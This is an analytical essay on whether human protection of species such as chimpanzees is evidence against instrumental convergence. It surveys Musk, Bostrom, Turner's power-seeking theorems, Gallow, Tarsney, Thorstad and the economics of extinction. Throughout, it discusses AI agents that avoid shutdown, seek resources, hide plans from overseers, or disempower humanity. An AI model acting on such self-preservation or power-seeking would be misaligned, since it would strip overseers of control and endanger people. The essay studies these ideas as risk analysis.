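# Human conservation of other species as evidence against instrumental convergence

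## The argument from conservation and the ideas it rests on

Humans protect some species that they could easily wipe out. In debates about AI, some people cite this as evidence against instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for so many different final goals that most capable agents have reason to seek them. Many arguments that advanced AI endangers humanity depend on this thesis. If it holds, then whatever goal its makers gave it, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) would have reason to gather land, energy and raw materials, including the land and energy that humans use. Critics of the thesis point out that humans already have overwhelming power over other species and still set aside reserves for wildlife. Their opponents reply that humans happen to value nature, so human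 behavior is not evidence of what an agent without that value would do.

### Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk is the argument's most prominent advocate. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'*, 2023). As Fox News reported it, he argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. As a precedent, he said that humanity could decide to hunt down and kill all the chimpanzees, but people are "actually glad that they exist" and aspire to protect their habitats (quoted in Shubhendu Vatsa, *Elon Musk Plans New AI Platform to Save Humanity from 'Annihilation'*, and ZME Science; the parallel is also reported in UnHerd, 2023). In the same interview he warned of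 a chance of "civilizational destruction" that might be small but was not trivial, so he was not claiming that AI in general is safe.

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he repeated his argument from curiosity but left out the comparison with chimpanzees. He said a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because a world with humans in it is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which raises the question of whose morality to use, and called it the best safety idea he could come up with. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks and argues against them in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

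Musk returned to the subject on Joe Rogan's podcast on October 31, 2025 (Smart, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*). According to Speak's machine transcript of the episode, *#2404*, he said that nobody will control a digital superintelligence any more than a chimp controls humans. Late in the conversation he returned to his more hopeful argument, saying that if people push AI toward truth-seeking and curiosity, it will want to take care of humanity "because we're interesting."

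Musk gave the argument at greater length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. He hoped for more than a protected zone for humans, with an AI that would want human civilization to grow. He added that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a minuscule number of extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the atoms on Earth. Musk had already conceded that "these things are only probabilities."

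Musk had told the same story as a warning in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into very small habitats. Few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and some of them are in zoos. He compared even their jungles to big cages because the limits are so narrow. He called that "one possible outcome for us."

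The two accounts are compatible. Chimpanzees survive partly because people have decided to let them, and they survive on the land that people have not taken. Anyone who cites this record as evidence has to say which part of it counts. The chimpanzees' survival fits poorly with the idea that a powerful agent strips its surroundings bare, while the shrinking of their forests fits it rather well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, published a short reply in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to the question *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* is that the human preference for preserving nature "looks like another weird contingent drive." By contingent they mean that humans ended up with this drive and that other minds need not. They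 expect an AI to end up with strange and complicated desires of its own, so that a humanlike fondness for the natural world is an unlikely thing to find among them. (They have a second line of reply, about what a preserving AI might do to the people it preserved.)

The claim that the human drive is contingent is about history and psychology, and it needs evidence. If most intelligent creatures that live in groups would come to care about weaker ones, the drive would be less of an accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and their reply would be much less convincing.

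### Wanting a thing and wanting it for something

The dispute depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental value. A terminal value, also called a final goal or an intrinsic value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else it wants. Hardly anyone wants a bus ticket except as a way to get somewhere, such as work.

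People can value a forest instrumentally or terminally. A city that protects a forest because the trees keep its reservoir clean values it instrumentally, and should lose interest if someone invents a cheaper filter. A donor who will never visit the forest and only wants it to continue existing values it terminally. Both pay for the same fence and rangers, so we can conclude very little from the protection of chimpanzees until we know why people protect them.

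Instrumental convergence is a claim about the means that agents use to reach their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody has told the robot to protect itself or acquire resources. But it can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and no reason to consider other people's safety unless someone has given it one. Nearly all of this reasoning would also apply to a robot whose goal was to prove theorems or make umbrellas. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives," meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

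The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and a more careful statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some instrumental values, he argued, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five. An agent does better at most goals if it:

- goes on existing;
- keeps its present goals, since an agent that will want something else next year is less likely to bring about what it wants now;
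- becomes more intelligent;
- has better technology;
- has more resources.

Conservation bears mainly on the last item, resource acquisition. Resources are useful to nearly every agent because they can serve many different goals. The same electricity can run a telescope or a casino. An agent is also seldom worse off for having more resources, since it can leave the surplus unused. A forest where chimpanzees live could provide timber, farmland and sometimes ore, yet humans have left some of this forest standing even though they are able to clear it. How much this weakens the thesis depends on whether the thesis claims that many agents have a reason to acquire resources or that every agent will acquire them.

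Even the strongest version of instrumental convergence allows for agents whose final goals require forests. A person who wants chimpanzees to exist counts the felling of a forest as a loss and will weigh it against the price of the timber. She also still behaves as Bostrom would expect. Conservation charities raise money, buy land, cultivate politicians and take care not to go bankrupt, much as other ambitious organizations do. They are an excellent illustration of instrumental convergence because they seek resources and their own survival in order to protect animals.

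### Cleverness without kindness

The same 2012 paper also presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Bostrom saw nothing paradoxical in an extremely capable AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular beach or to compute the digits of pi forever. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom was arguing against the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be wise and decent. He listed benevolent concern for others and scientific curiosity among the values that shouldn't be assumed to come with intelligence.

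Patel put a simple version of the point to Musk. Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics, so they sought the truth in at least one area, but few people would have wanted them to have more power because of it. Musk answered that a scientist stuck inside a system can do physics there without believing in the system. That was surely true of some of them. But to restore the link between truth-seeking and good values, it would have to be true of all of them, which is unlikely in two large scientific establishments.

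Human conservation does not count against the orthogonality thesis, which allows for an intelligent species that loves chimpanzees as well as one that loves only sand. To threaten the thesis, someone would have to show that intelligence itself tends to produce love for other species, so that a species that loves only sand could not exist. Musk's plan to make an AI curious assumes something close to orthogonality, because the plan would be unnecessary if intelligence brought good values with it. He told Patel that humans could not expect to keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves and should try to give it the right values.

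The case for worrying about AI uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that a superintelligence might have a goal that gives no weight to people. It then uses instrumental convergence to argue that such a goal, however harmless it sounds, would lead the AI to compete with people for what they need.

### Two questions in one

Musk's chimpanzee example bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether human conservation refutes instrumental convergence. The other is whether it gives any reason to hope that an AI would spare humans.

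Refuting instrumental convergence would require an agent that had no stake in a species and could have profited by taking what the species lived on, but held back anyway. Musk's example doesn't fit, because he says people leave chimpanzees alone out of gladness that chimpanzees exist, which gives people a stake in them. If that is the whole explanation, humans are a powerful agent acting on one of its final goals, which no version of instrumental convergence rules out. But much of what humans protect may have a different explanation. Reserves can bring in tourists and keep rivers clean, and some land stays wild because nobody can make money from it. These cases need sorting by explanation before anyone can say whether human conservation is a counterexample.

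Even if conservation is fully compatible with instrumental convergence, we could still hope that an AI would care about people. Humans acquired their concern for weaker creatures somehow, and an AI that learned most of what it knows from human writing might acquire something similar, or its makers might manage to instill it. Conversely, if conservation did refute the thesis, so that capable agents in general had no strong pull toward resources, a particular AI might still want something that left no room for people.

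A page in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* discusses the suggestion that AIs might keep humans around in the way that humans try to preserve nature. They claim that the human drive to preserve nature is contingent. This claim also bears on whether human conservation is evidence against instrumental convergence, because a drive peculiar to humans doesn't show what agents without it would do.

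One weakness in Musk's version of the hope is that his precedent and his plan involve different kinds of value. People who are glad that chimpanzees exist value them as an end, but an AI whose final goal is to understand the universe would value humans only as a means to understanding, and only until it found a better source of it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the fruit flies. He imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, or one that dissects a few thousand people, learns the basic principles and runs simulations from then on. He also notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, found out what happened, and gone back to drowning rats.

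Musk's remark to Patel about robots and solar cells is a partial answer, since an AI may use very few of its resources by leaving the original humans in place. The remark does not show that a curious AI would care whether they were happy.

A defender could repair the argument by asking for an AI that is glad humans exist, instead of one that finds them interesting. The plan would then match the precedent, but it would depend on whether anyone can give an AI a value of their choosing. Alexander doubts that anyone can at present, because developers reward an AI for behavior that looks curious, and many different goals would produce the same behavior during training. For example, an AI whose goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and send probes to Neptune, just as a curious AI would. Once it was powerful enough, it might notice that this goal would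 be easiest to achieve in an empty solar system.

The dispute is easiest to judge in this order:

1. Fix the claim under test, since a single counterexample is fatal to some versions of instrumental convergence and harmless to others.
2. Work out what an indifferent agent, one whose final goals give no weight for or against other species, would do with them.
3. Examine why humans conserve, and how much of the protection is a means to human ends.
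4. Weigh the evidence, allowing for the fact that it comes from one species with inconsistent preferences.
5. Ask what carries over to artificial agents, including what it would cost them to spare humans and what sort of life the spared would have.

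## Which versions of instrumental convergence a counterexample can refute

People use the name "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. Three of them matter for the argument from conservation:

- The universal version: every capable agent takes all the resources it can, whatever its final goals.
- The tendency version: resources help with most final goals, so most agents have some reason to seek them.
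- The strong version: the tendency is powerful enough that capable AI would disempower humanity.

A single clear case of costly protection would refute the universal version. Protection is costly in this sense when it leaves the protector worse off even after counting every use the species has, from tourism to clean water. If people keep one forest for its chimpanzees when they would have gained more by felling it, then at least one capable agent doesn't take all it can. (This treats humanity as one agent with fairly consistent preferences, which is generous.)

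The same forest doesn't refute the tendency version, which concerns most agents, just as a tall jockey doesn't refute the claim that jockeys tend to be short. To refute it, a critic would have to show that resources are useless or a nuisance for a large share of possible final goals. The strong version is a forecast about AI. It could be true despite any number of human exceptions if AI systems lacked whatever holds humans back. Even if humans had used up every resource on the planet, the forecast could still be false.

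### Whether anyone holds the universal version

Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence allows for exceptions. His 2012 definition covers "a wide range of final goals" rather than all of them, and describes values that are only "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents," where "many" need not mean most. His best-known example sounds bolder, but it is also qualified. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi would, "in many situations," have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats.

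Later writers often drop the hedges. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, says that convergent goals appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives," but its next sentence uses Bostrom's phrase "wide range." Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, writes that capable agents converge on the same subgoals "whatever their terminal goal." He then quotes Bostrom's hedged sentence in support, and later warns that a well-known theorem covers most goals, "not literally all." The universal wording seems to be shorthand. A reader who has seen only that wording can fairly cite chimpanzee reserves against it, but these writers could drop it without losing much.

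The claim that every possible agent would seek resources would be false even if no human had ever protected an animal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia has no use for a hoard of resources, and gathering one would only delay the milk. Gallow also proves that in any realistic decision, for each available act, infinitely many possible sets of desires would make that act the single best choice. So some possible agents would leave a forest alone even if that meant giving up a great deal, and others would burn it down for no gain.

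### A reason to take and a decision to take

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these into two claims, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization concerns what would help achieve goals. Money, for example, would raise the chance of achieving a great many of them. Goal Pursuit concerns what agents are likely to pursue, and agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

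Gallow points to the same gap with a different example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might well fail. Clark makes a similar distinction about freedom from human interference. An agent has an incentive to reduce the chance that humans will override it if some way of doing so would serve its goals on balance; otherwise, Clark says, it has only "a regret."

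Like Thorstad, a landowner may leave a forest standing because of her other values, such as her love for the forest. Or, like Gallow, she may be put off by the price, if the road for hauling out the timber would cost more than the timber would fetch. In both cases she could still use the money, so she has a reason to fell the trees, but something else outweighs it. Conservation therefore shows that people don't always act on their reasons to take resources. To count against the tendency version, it would have to show that they had no such reasons.

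Caring about forests doesn't remove the reasons to acquire resources. Wildlife charities raise money and buy land, and a sensible one might even sell a small wood to buy a larger one. People who take vows of poverty would be better counterexamples to the tendency version, because owning things gets in the way of what they want, but there are few of them.

### Counting goals

The tendency version needs an account of what "most final goals" means, since nobody can list all possible goals and count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical one. It uses reward functions, which assign a number to every state the world can be in, and optimal policies, which are the ways of acting that collect the most reward.

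In a small example of this counting, an agent can go left and get outcome A, or go right and choose between outcomes B and C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Going left is best only in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. The count is the same for any three different rewards, such as 100, 2 and 1. If nothing favors one outcome over another in advance, going right is best for two thirds of the possible goals.

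Turner and colleagues generalize this. Suppose the outcomes available after one action can be relabeled to match some, but not all, of the outcomes available after another. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, for any reward function, if you consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the larger set of outcomes as favor the smaller. This comparison is the theorem's definition of "most".

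They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from where it stands:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with outcome A has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between B and C has a power of 2/3.

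Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game reaches a single final state, but while the player is alive, it can still reach thousands of others. So most reward functions make avoiding the ghost the best long-run choice, including ones unrelated to the game's score. The researchers conclude that agents of this kind would also tend to avoid being switched off, since designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave.

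The theorem is less helpful on forests, because it doesn't settle whether optimal agents would tend to fell them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. One of their examples suggests a reason to leave forests standing. In a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Extinction removes options in much the same way. An agent can fell a living forest next year, but it can't easily bring back one it has already felled. But the proceeds from felling the forest would also open up options, and the theorem doesn't determine which choice is favored because neither set of options clearly contains a copy of the other.

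The proof doesn't depend on human behavior. Turner and colleagues mention money and a physically restrained person only to explain what they mean by power, and they stress that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, not from imagining machines as people. Human conservation can't contradict such a result, because someone who goes left out of love for outcome A has one of the third of goals that favor going left.

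### What "most goals" leaves out

The count gives every shuffled version of a goal the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. If outcome A is "do what the user asked," and the designers have spent a year training the agent to prefer it, the fraction of two thirds is a poor guide to which outcome the agent will choose. Turner and colleagues answer that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is an engineering claim that the theorem doesn't prove.

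The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If A comes in three slightly different forms, three of the five outcomes lie to the left, and most goals favor going left. Thorstad bases an objection on this. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there.

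Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept the result, which would mean humans could make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. He finds this response more sensible, but it means abandoning the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but the step from counting goals to forecasting behavior needs further support.

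Alexander Turner, the lead author, has since called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" on his website, TurnTrout. He thinks a later paper communicates worries about power-seeking better, because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. Its central idea is retargetability, which roughly means that changing the settings of a procedure for choosing actions would make it pursue a different goal. Turner's extended results cover satisficers, which settle for a good enough outcome, and even planners that choose the plan whose expected value is closest to a randomly generated number. So the tendency doesn't require perfect optimizers. But, as Clark notes, these results still describe tendencies across a space of goals and establish nothing about any particular agent.

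### Gallow's random agent

Gallow grants the assumptions that a superintelligence will have desires and that, without careful design, those desires will be like a random draw from all possible ones. In a one-off choice between two acts, such a draw makes neither act more likely. For example, the superintelligence is as likely to prefer clearing a forest to leaving it as the reverse.

With three or more options, Sia is somewhat biased toward acts that leave less to chance. In one example, she chooses three acts that differ in this way with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. In decisions with several stages, she also leans toward acts that give her more choices later, and in many cases toward keeping the desires she has.

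Gallow uses a game to explain why Sia leans toward having choices later. Each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next day's, and the game ends once she takes one. With five prizes, the chance that the first is her favorite is one in five, so she waits four times out of five. The same reasoning applies at Turner's fork.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. All else being equal, a Sia who sticks to her plans is much more likely to play Russian roulette, because more possible plans begin that way. Gallow finds support for only one of the means on Bostrom's list, preserving one's desires. He calls the thesis "mostly false," and he thinks the biases he found lend at best weak support to the conclusion that superintelligence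 would probably bring catastrophe.

When the paper circulated online, one reader objected that none of its decisions involved anything like gathering resources, which matters because of what it lets an agent do later. Gallow replied that he aimed to prove things about every decision, not about a particular one. The reply works for his result about one-off choices, but a one-off choice has no later stage at which resources could be useful. For decisions in stages, he does find a bias toward having more choices, and people often want money because it gives them more choices. His roulette example shows that having more money and having more choices can differ, though the example needs an odd game. Another reader questioned his assumption that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly.

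Clark answers that his own argument doesn't depend on a random draw. The possibility that humans will revoke an agent's goal at any moment lowers its expected success at any goal that doesn't depend on human welfare, so the agent has something to gain by reducing that risk. Clark restricts this claim to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected. He concedes to Gallow that knowing which way an agent is pulled, but not how strongly, gives "an incentive, not a prediction." The strong version goes beyond the tendency version by predicting what agents will do.

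Gallow uses people only as illustrations. For example, someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to choose 500,000,000. He warns against projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence. This warning counts equally against Musk's inference from chimpanzee reserves that an AI would look after people and against the inference from human land-grabbing that an AI would grab land.

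### When power predicts behavior

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends more of the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. He asks how likely an agent with random goals is to choose the more powerful position. A kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as to refuse it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to choose it.

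At least one kind of power meets the strongest standard. If an option widens the range of available lotteries in every direction, an agent with random goals will choose it with probability 1, because it can then get a little more of whatever it prefers. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, though he says this treatment takes quite a bit of idealization.

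This is close to a proof of the universal version for one special case, and conservation doesn't refute it. Felling a forest brings in money but rules out every future in which that forest is still standing. Because felling opens some futures and closes others, the result doesn't apply to it. Tarsney expects most real choices to involve such trade-offs.

He also shows that no measure can rank every pair of situations by power and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two offers. Under the first, it rules out one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. Under the second, it picks one outcome to have a one-half chance, and the other three get one sixth each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome does better with the first offer, which satisfies it for certain, than with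 the second, which satisfies it five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second offer, which gives it a one-half chance instead of one in three. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they face can't say which offer gives more power.

The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power would let it bring about any outcome with certainty, so almost any goal gives it reason to want that power. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present human one, where nobody can hope for anything close to that. Seeking power there is risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. If AI agents end up in a world like that, he says, the convergence of their reasons may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

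His paper uses human behavior mainly for this comparison, which concerns people's limited power over one another. Humanity's power over chimpanzees is fairly close to absolute. But Tarsney's result concerns whether an agent would seek such power, and leaves open what the agent would do once it had it. A species that could exterminate chimpanzees but conserves them is using its power to get an outcome it prefers, not turning power down.

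Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. He thinks power becomes partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, which is the situation people fear with AI.

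### From seeking power to disempowering people

The strong version has defenders. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky writing in 2023 that the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Bostrom is more tentative, writing that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument that catastrophe is the default outcome.

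Thorstad calls the strong version Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. On this view, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He notes that most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank, and very few seek control over all of humanity, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. Each step requires a stronger motive than the one before, so evidence that agents want some power doesn't show that they want enough to disempower humanity.

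Thorstad examines two defenses. The informal one is that humans will probably deploy AI with the wrong goals. He agrees that some misalignment is likely, but points out that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned though harmless. The strong version requires an AI that cares far too little about disempowering people, or that cares about something else enough to outweigh that concern.

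The usual examples come from simple systems. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments because it kept chopping as fast as it could. Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions and morality much better than these systems do. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up research if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and explained why.

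The refusal is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognize the moral objection, but not what an agent with real tools and a long task would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humans would be unlikely to tell us its plans, and such a system would also refuse.

The formal defense relies on theorems like Turner's. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had already raised five challenges to them. In the later paper, besides raising the Dreamland problem, he argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain why an AI trying to disempower humans would be hard to stop, but it gives no reason to think that the AI would try. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want as much of it as possible in order to save the whales.

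Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swapped versions that favor crime but makes him no more likely to be a criminal. He expects something similar of an AI with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training, even if neither is perfect.

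Thorstad's paper relies on human behavior more than the others do. The bank example needs only one person to show that someone can have a reason to take something and still not decide to take it, and a protected forest would show this just as well. The example of the old lady also assumes that training gives an AI values much as an upbringing gives them to a person, so that bad values are not as likely as good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this when they call the human fondness for nature contingent.

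Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that a capable AI wouldn't hold back, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it would.

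## What an agent with no concern for nature would do with other species

Sparing a species is evidence of concern only if an agent without concern would have wiped it out. The argument from conservation therefore needs an account of what an indifferent agent would do with other species. Such an agent might keep some species alive for its own benefit, just as a dairy farmer who feels nothing for cows still keeps them. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar agent, the owner of an animal population who wants only money.

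### Animals as money in the bank

A common explanation of overhunting is that nobody owns the animals. A whaler who leaves a whale alive is probably leaving it for another whaler. In *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a single owner would sometimes kill every animal.

The simplest version of his model starts with how fast a population of N animals grows in a year:

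F(N) = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate when animals are few, and K is the number the habitat can support. The population grows fastest at half of K and stops growing at K. The owner can sell any animal at a fixed price, and catching it costs nothing. The discount rate, d, is the yearly return the owner could get by investing the money elsewhere.

If the owner kills one more animal and invests the price, the money earns d a year. If the owner leaves the animal alive, the population's yearly growth changes by r(1 − 2N/K). It pays to leave animals alive as long as this extra growth is greater than d, so the best stock to keep is the one at which the two are equal:

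N* = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

Suppose that r is 5 percent and K is 150,000.

| Discount rate | Animals kept | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 1,875 |
| 2% | 45,000 | 1,575 |
| 4% | 15,000 | 675 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, an owner who starts with a full habitat sells 105,000 animals at once and then 1,575 a year. That yearly income is worth 78,750 animals today, so the plan is worth 183,750 animals, compared with 150,000 for killing them all. At 5 percent, the same income is worth only 31,500 animals and the plan 136,500, so killing them all pays better.

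The price of an animal doesn't appear in the formula. When catching is free, doubling the price doubles both the value of keeping the herd and the money from selling it, so a valuable animal is no safer than a cheap one. It is safer only if it breeds faster or if the owner would earn less by investing the money elsewhere.

Blue whales are the standard example. In *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, Onofri and Nunes (2015) summarize Colin Clark's case that the whale population can grow by perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year at most, less than other investments can pay. They write that in strictly economic terms it would make sense to catch the whales quickly and reinvest the profits. According to *Economics of Environment*, a University of Houston radio script, if a company had killed every blue whale in 1960, the interest on its profits would by now exceed what it could earn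 by continuing to hunt.

The conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate. Some later surveys of Antarctic blue whales suggested they were increasing by about 8 percent a year. With that r and the same K, an owner with a 5 percent discount rate would keep about 28,000 whales instead of none.

Whalers nearly killed all the Antarctic blue whales. According to ECO Magazine's *Exploring Population Groups of the Antarctic Blue Whale*, the population fell from roughly 200,000 to little more than 300. *Suicide of the whaling industry*, a comment on a 1977 whaling meeting, treated the industry's decline as further proof of Colin Clark's thesis.

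That is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one owned the whales. Whatever its discount rate, each company had reason to take as many as it could before its rivals did.

The baseline therefore depends on whether there is one indifferent agent or many, because a crowd of indifferent hunters will destroy populations that a single indifferent owner would keep. The argument from conservation treats humanity as one agent, so its baseline should be the single owner. Against that baseline, a catch quota that keeps a fishery profitable is not evidence of concern for fish.

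### Catching costs and rival uses of land

Catching usually costs more as animals grow rare, so a living animal also benefits its owner by making the others cheaper to find. Colin Clark found that, with such costs, killing the whole population is sure to be the owner's best choice only if d is more than twice r and even the last animals can be caught at a profit. In the example above, that raises the threshold for d from 5 percent to 10. Between those two rates, the best choice depends on how far the price exceeds the cost of catching.

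Other economists got similar results by changing other assumptions. Sinn (1982) changed only the assumption about harvesting costs in an earlier model in which slow-breeding species die out, and found that even a species with very low growth should survive. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the benefit of a catch rises less than proportionally with its size, as happens when larger catches lower the price. Killing every animal was then best only if the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential and the initial population was small.

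For animals that anyone may hunt, Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, compared the smallest population worth hunting with the smallest that can sustain itself. If hunting stops being worthwhile while the population can still sustain itself, the species can recover. Large Ice Age animals were still worth hunting when too few were left to sustain the population. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, describes mammoths and mastodons as easy to hunt, valuable to kill and slow to breed. Better technology puts more species in the same position, and Taylor and Weder (2023) argue that technical progress may hasten extinctions by increasing what people can harvest from nature.

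All these models treat habitat as free. That is reasonable for whales, since the open ocean has few other uses, but land can usually grow something else. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, treats a species as one of many assets a state might hold. Other assets replace species with low value or slow growth, for example when people convert the species' land to another use.

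At a discount rate of 2 percent, the future catch from the herd of 45,000 is worth 78,750 animals, while killing the whole herd now would bring in 45,000. The herd is therefore worth 33,750 animals more alive than dead, or about $20 million if each animal sells for $600. An indifferent owner who could sell the cleared land to ranchers for more than that would kill the herd and sell the land, even though the herd breeds at well above the discount rate. The price of an animal matters here because the herd's value has to be compared with the land's.

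Many species could disappear this way without anyone hunting them. Swanson's approach also covers some cases that look like simple poaching, because a government that expects little return from elephants has little reason to pay for guards. By the usual estimates, the number of African elephants fell from about 1.34 million in 1979 to 609,000 in 1989, although the private ivory trade had been a crime in most of Africa for years.

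### Why an indifferent agent might spare a species

Selling animals is only one way to profit from them. An indifferent agent may also have these reasons to leave a species alone:

- It may depend on the species' services. Bees pollinate crops, and an agent that wants the crops needs the bees or something that does their job.
- It may want the information that living things contain. By the late 1980s, researchers had thoroughly screened only about 5,000 plant species for medical use, and some 40 of those were in prescription drugs.
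- It may want insurance. In 1970 a blight destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop, much of which came from a single susceptible strain. Breeders who have kept other varieties can replace a strain that fails.
- Extermination may cost more than it is worth. People could probably rid the seas of jellyfish with enough effort, but it is much cheaper to swim somewhere else.
- It may have no use for the place. Nobody has offered much for the deep ocean floor, so most of what lives there is safe from farmers.

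These reasons justify less protection than they seem to. Keeping species as insurance or for information may require only a seed bank or frozen tissue, and pollination requires enough bees, but not necessarily rare ones. The remaining mountain gorillas seem to perform no service that people couldn't easily replace. The benefits are also often spread across the whole world, so no single country gains enough to pay for protection. An indifferent humanity acting as one agent would still protect species for those benefits, so a conservation treaty may reflect self-interest rather than concern for nature.

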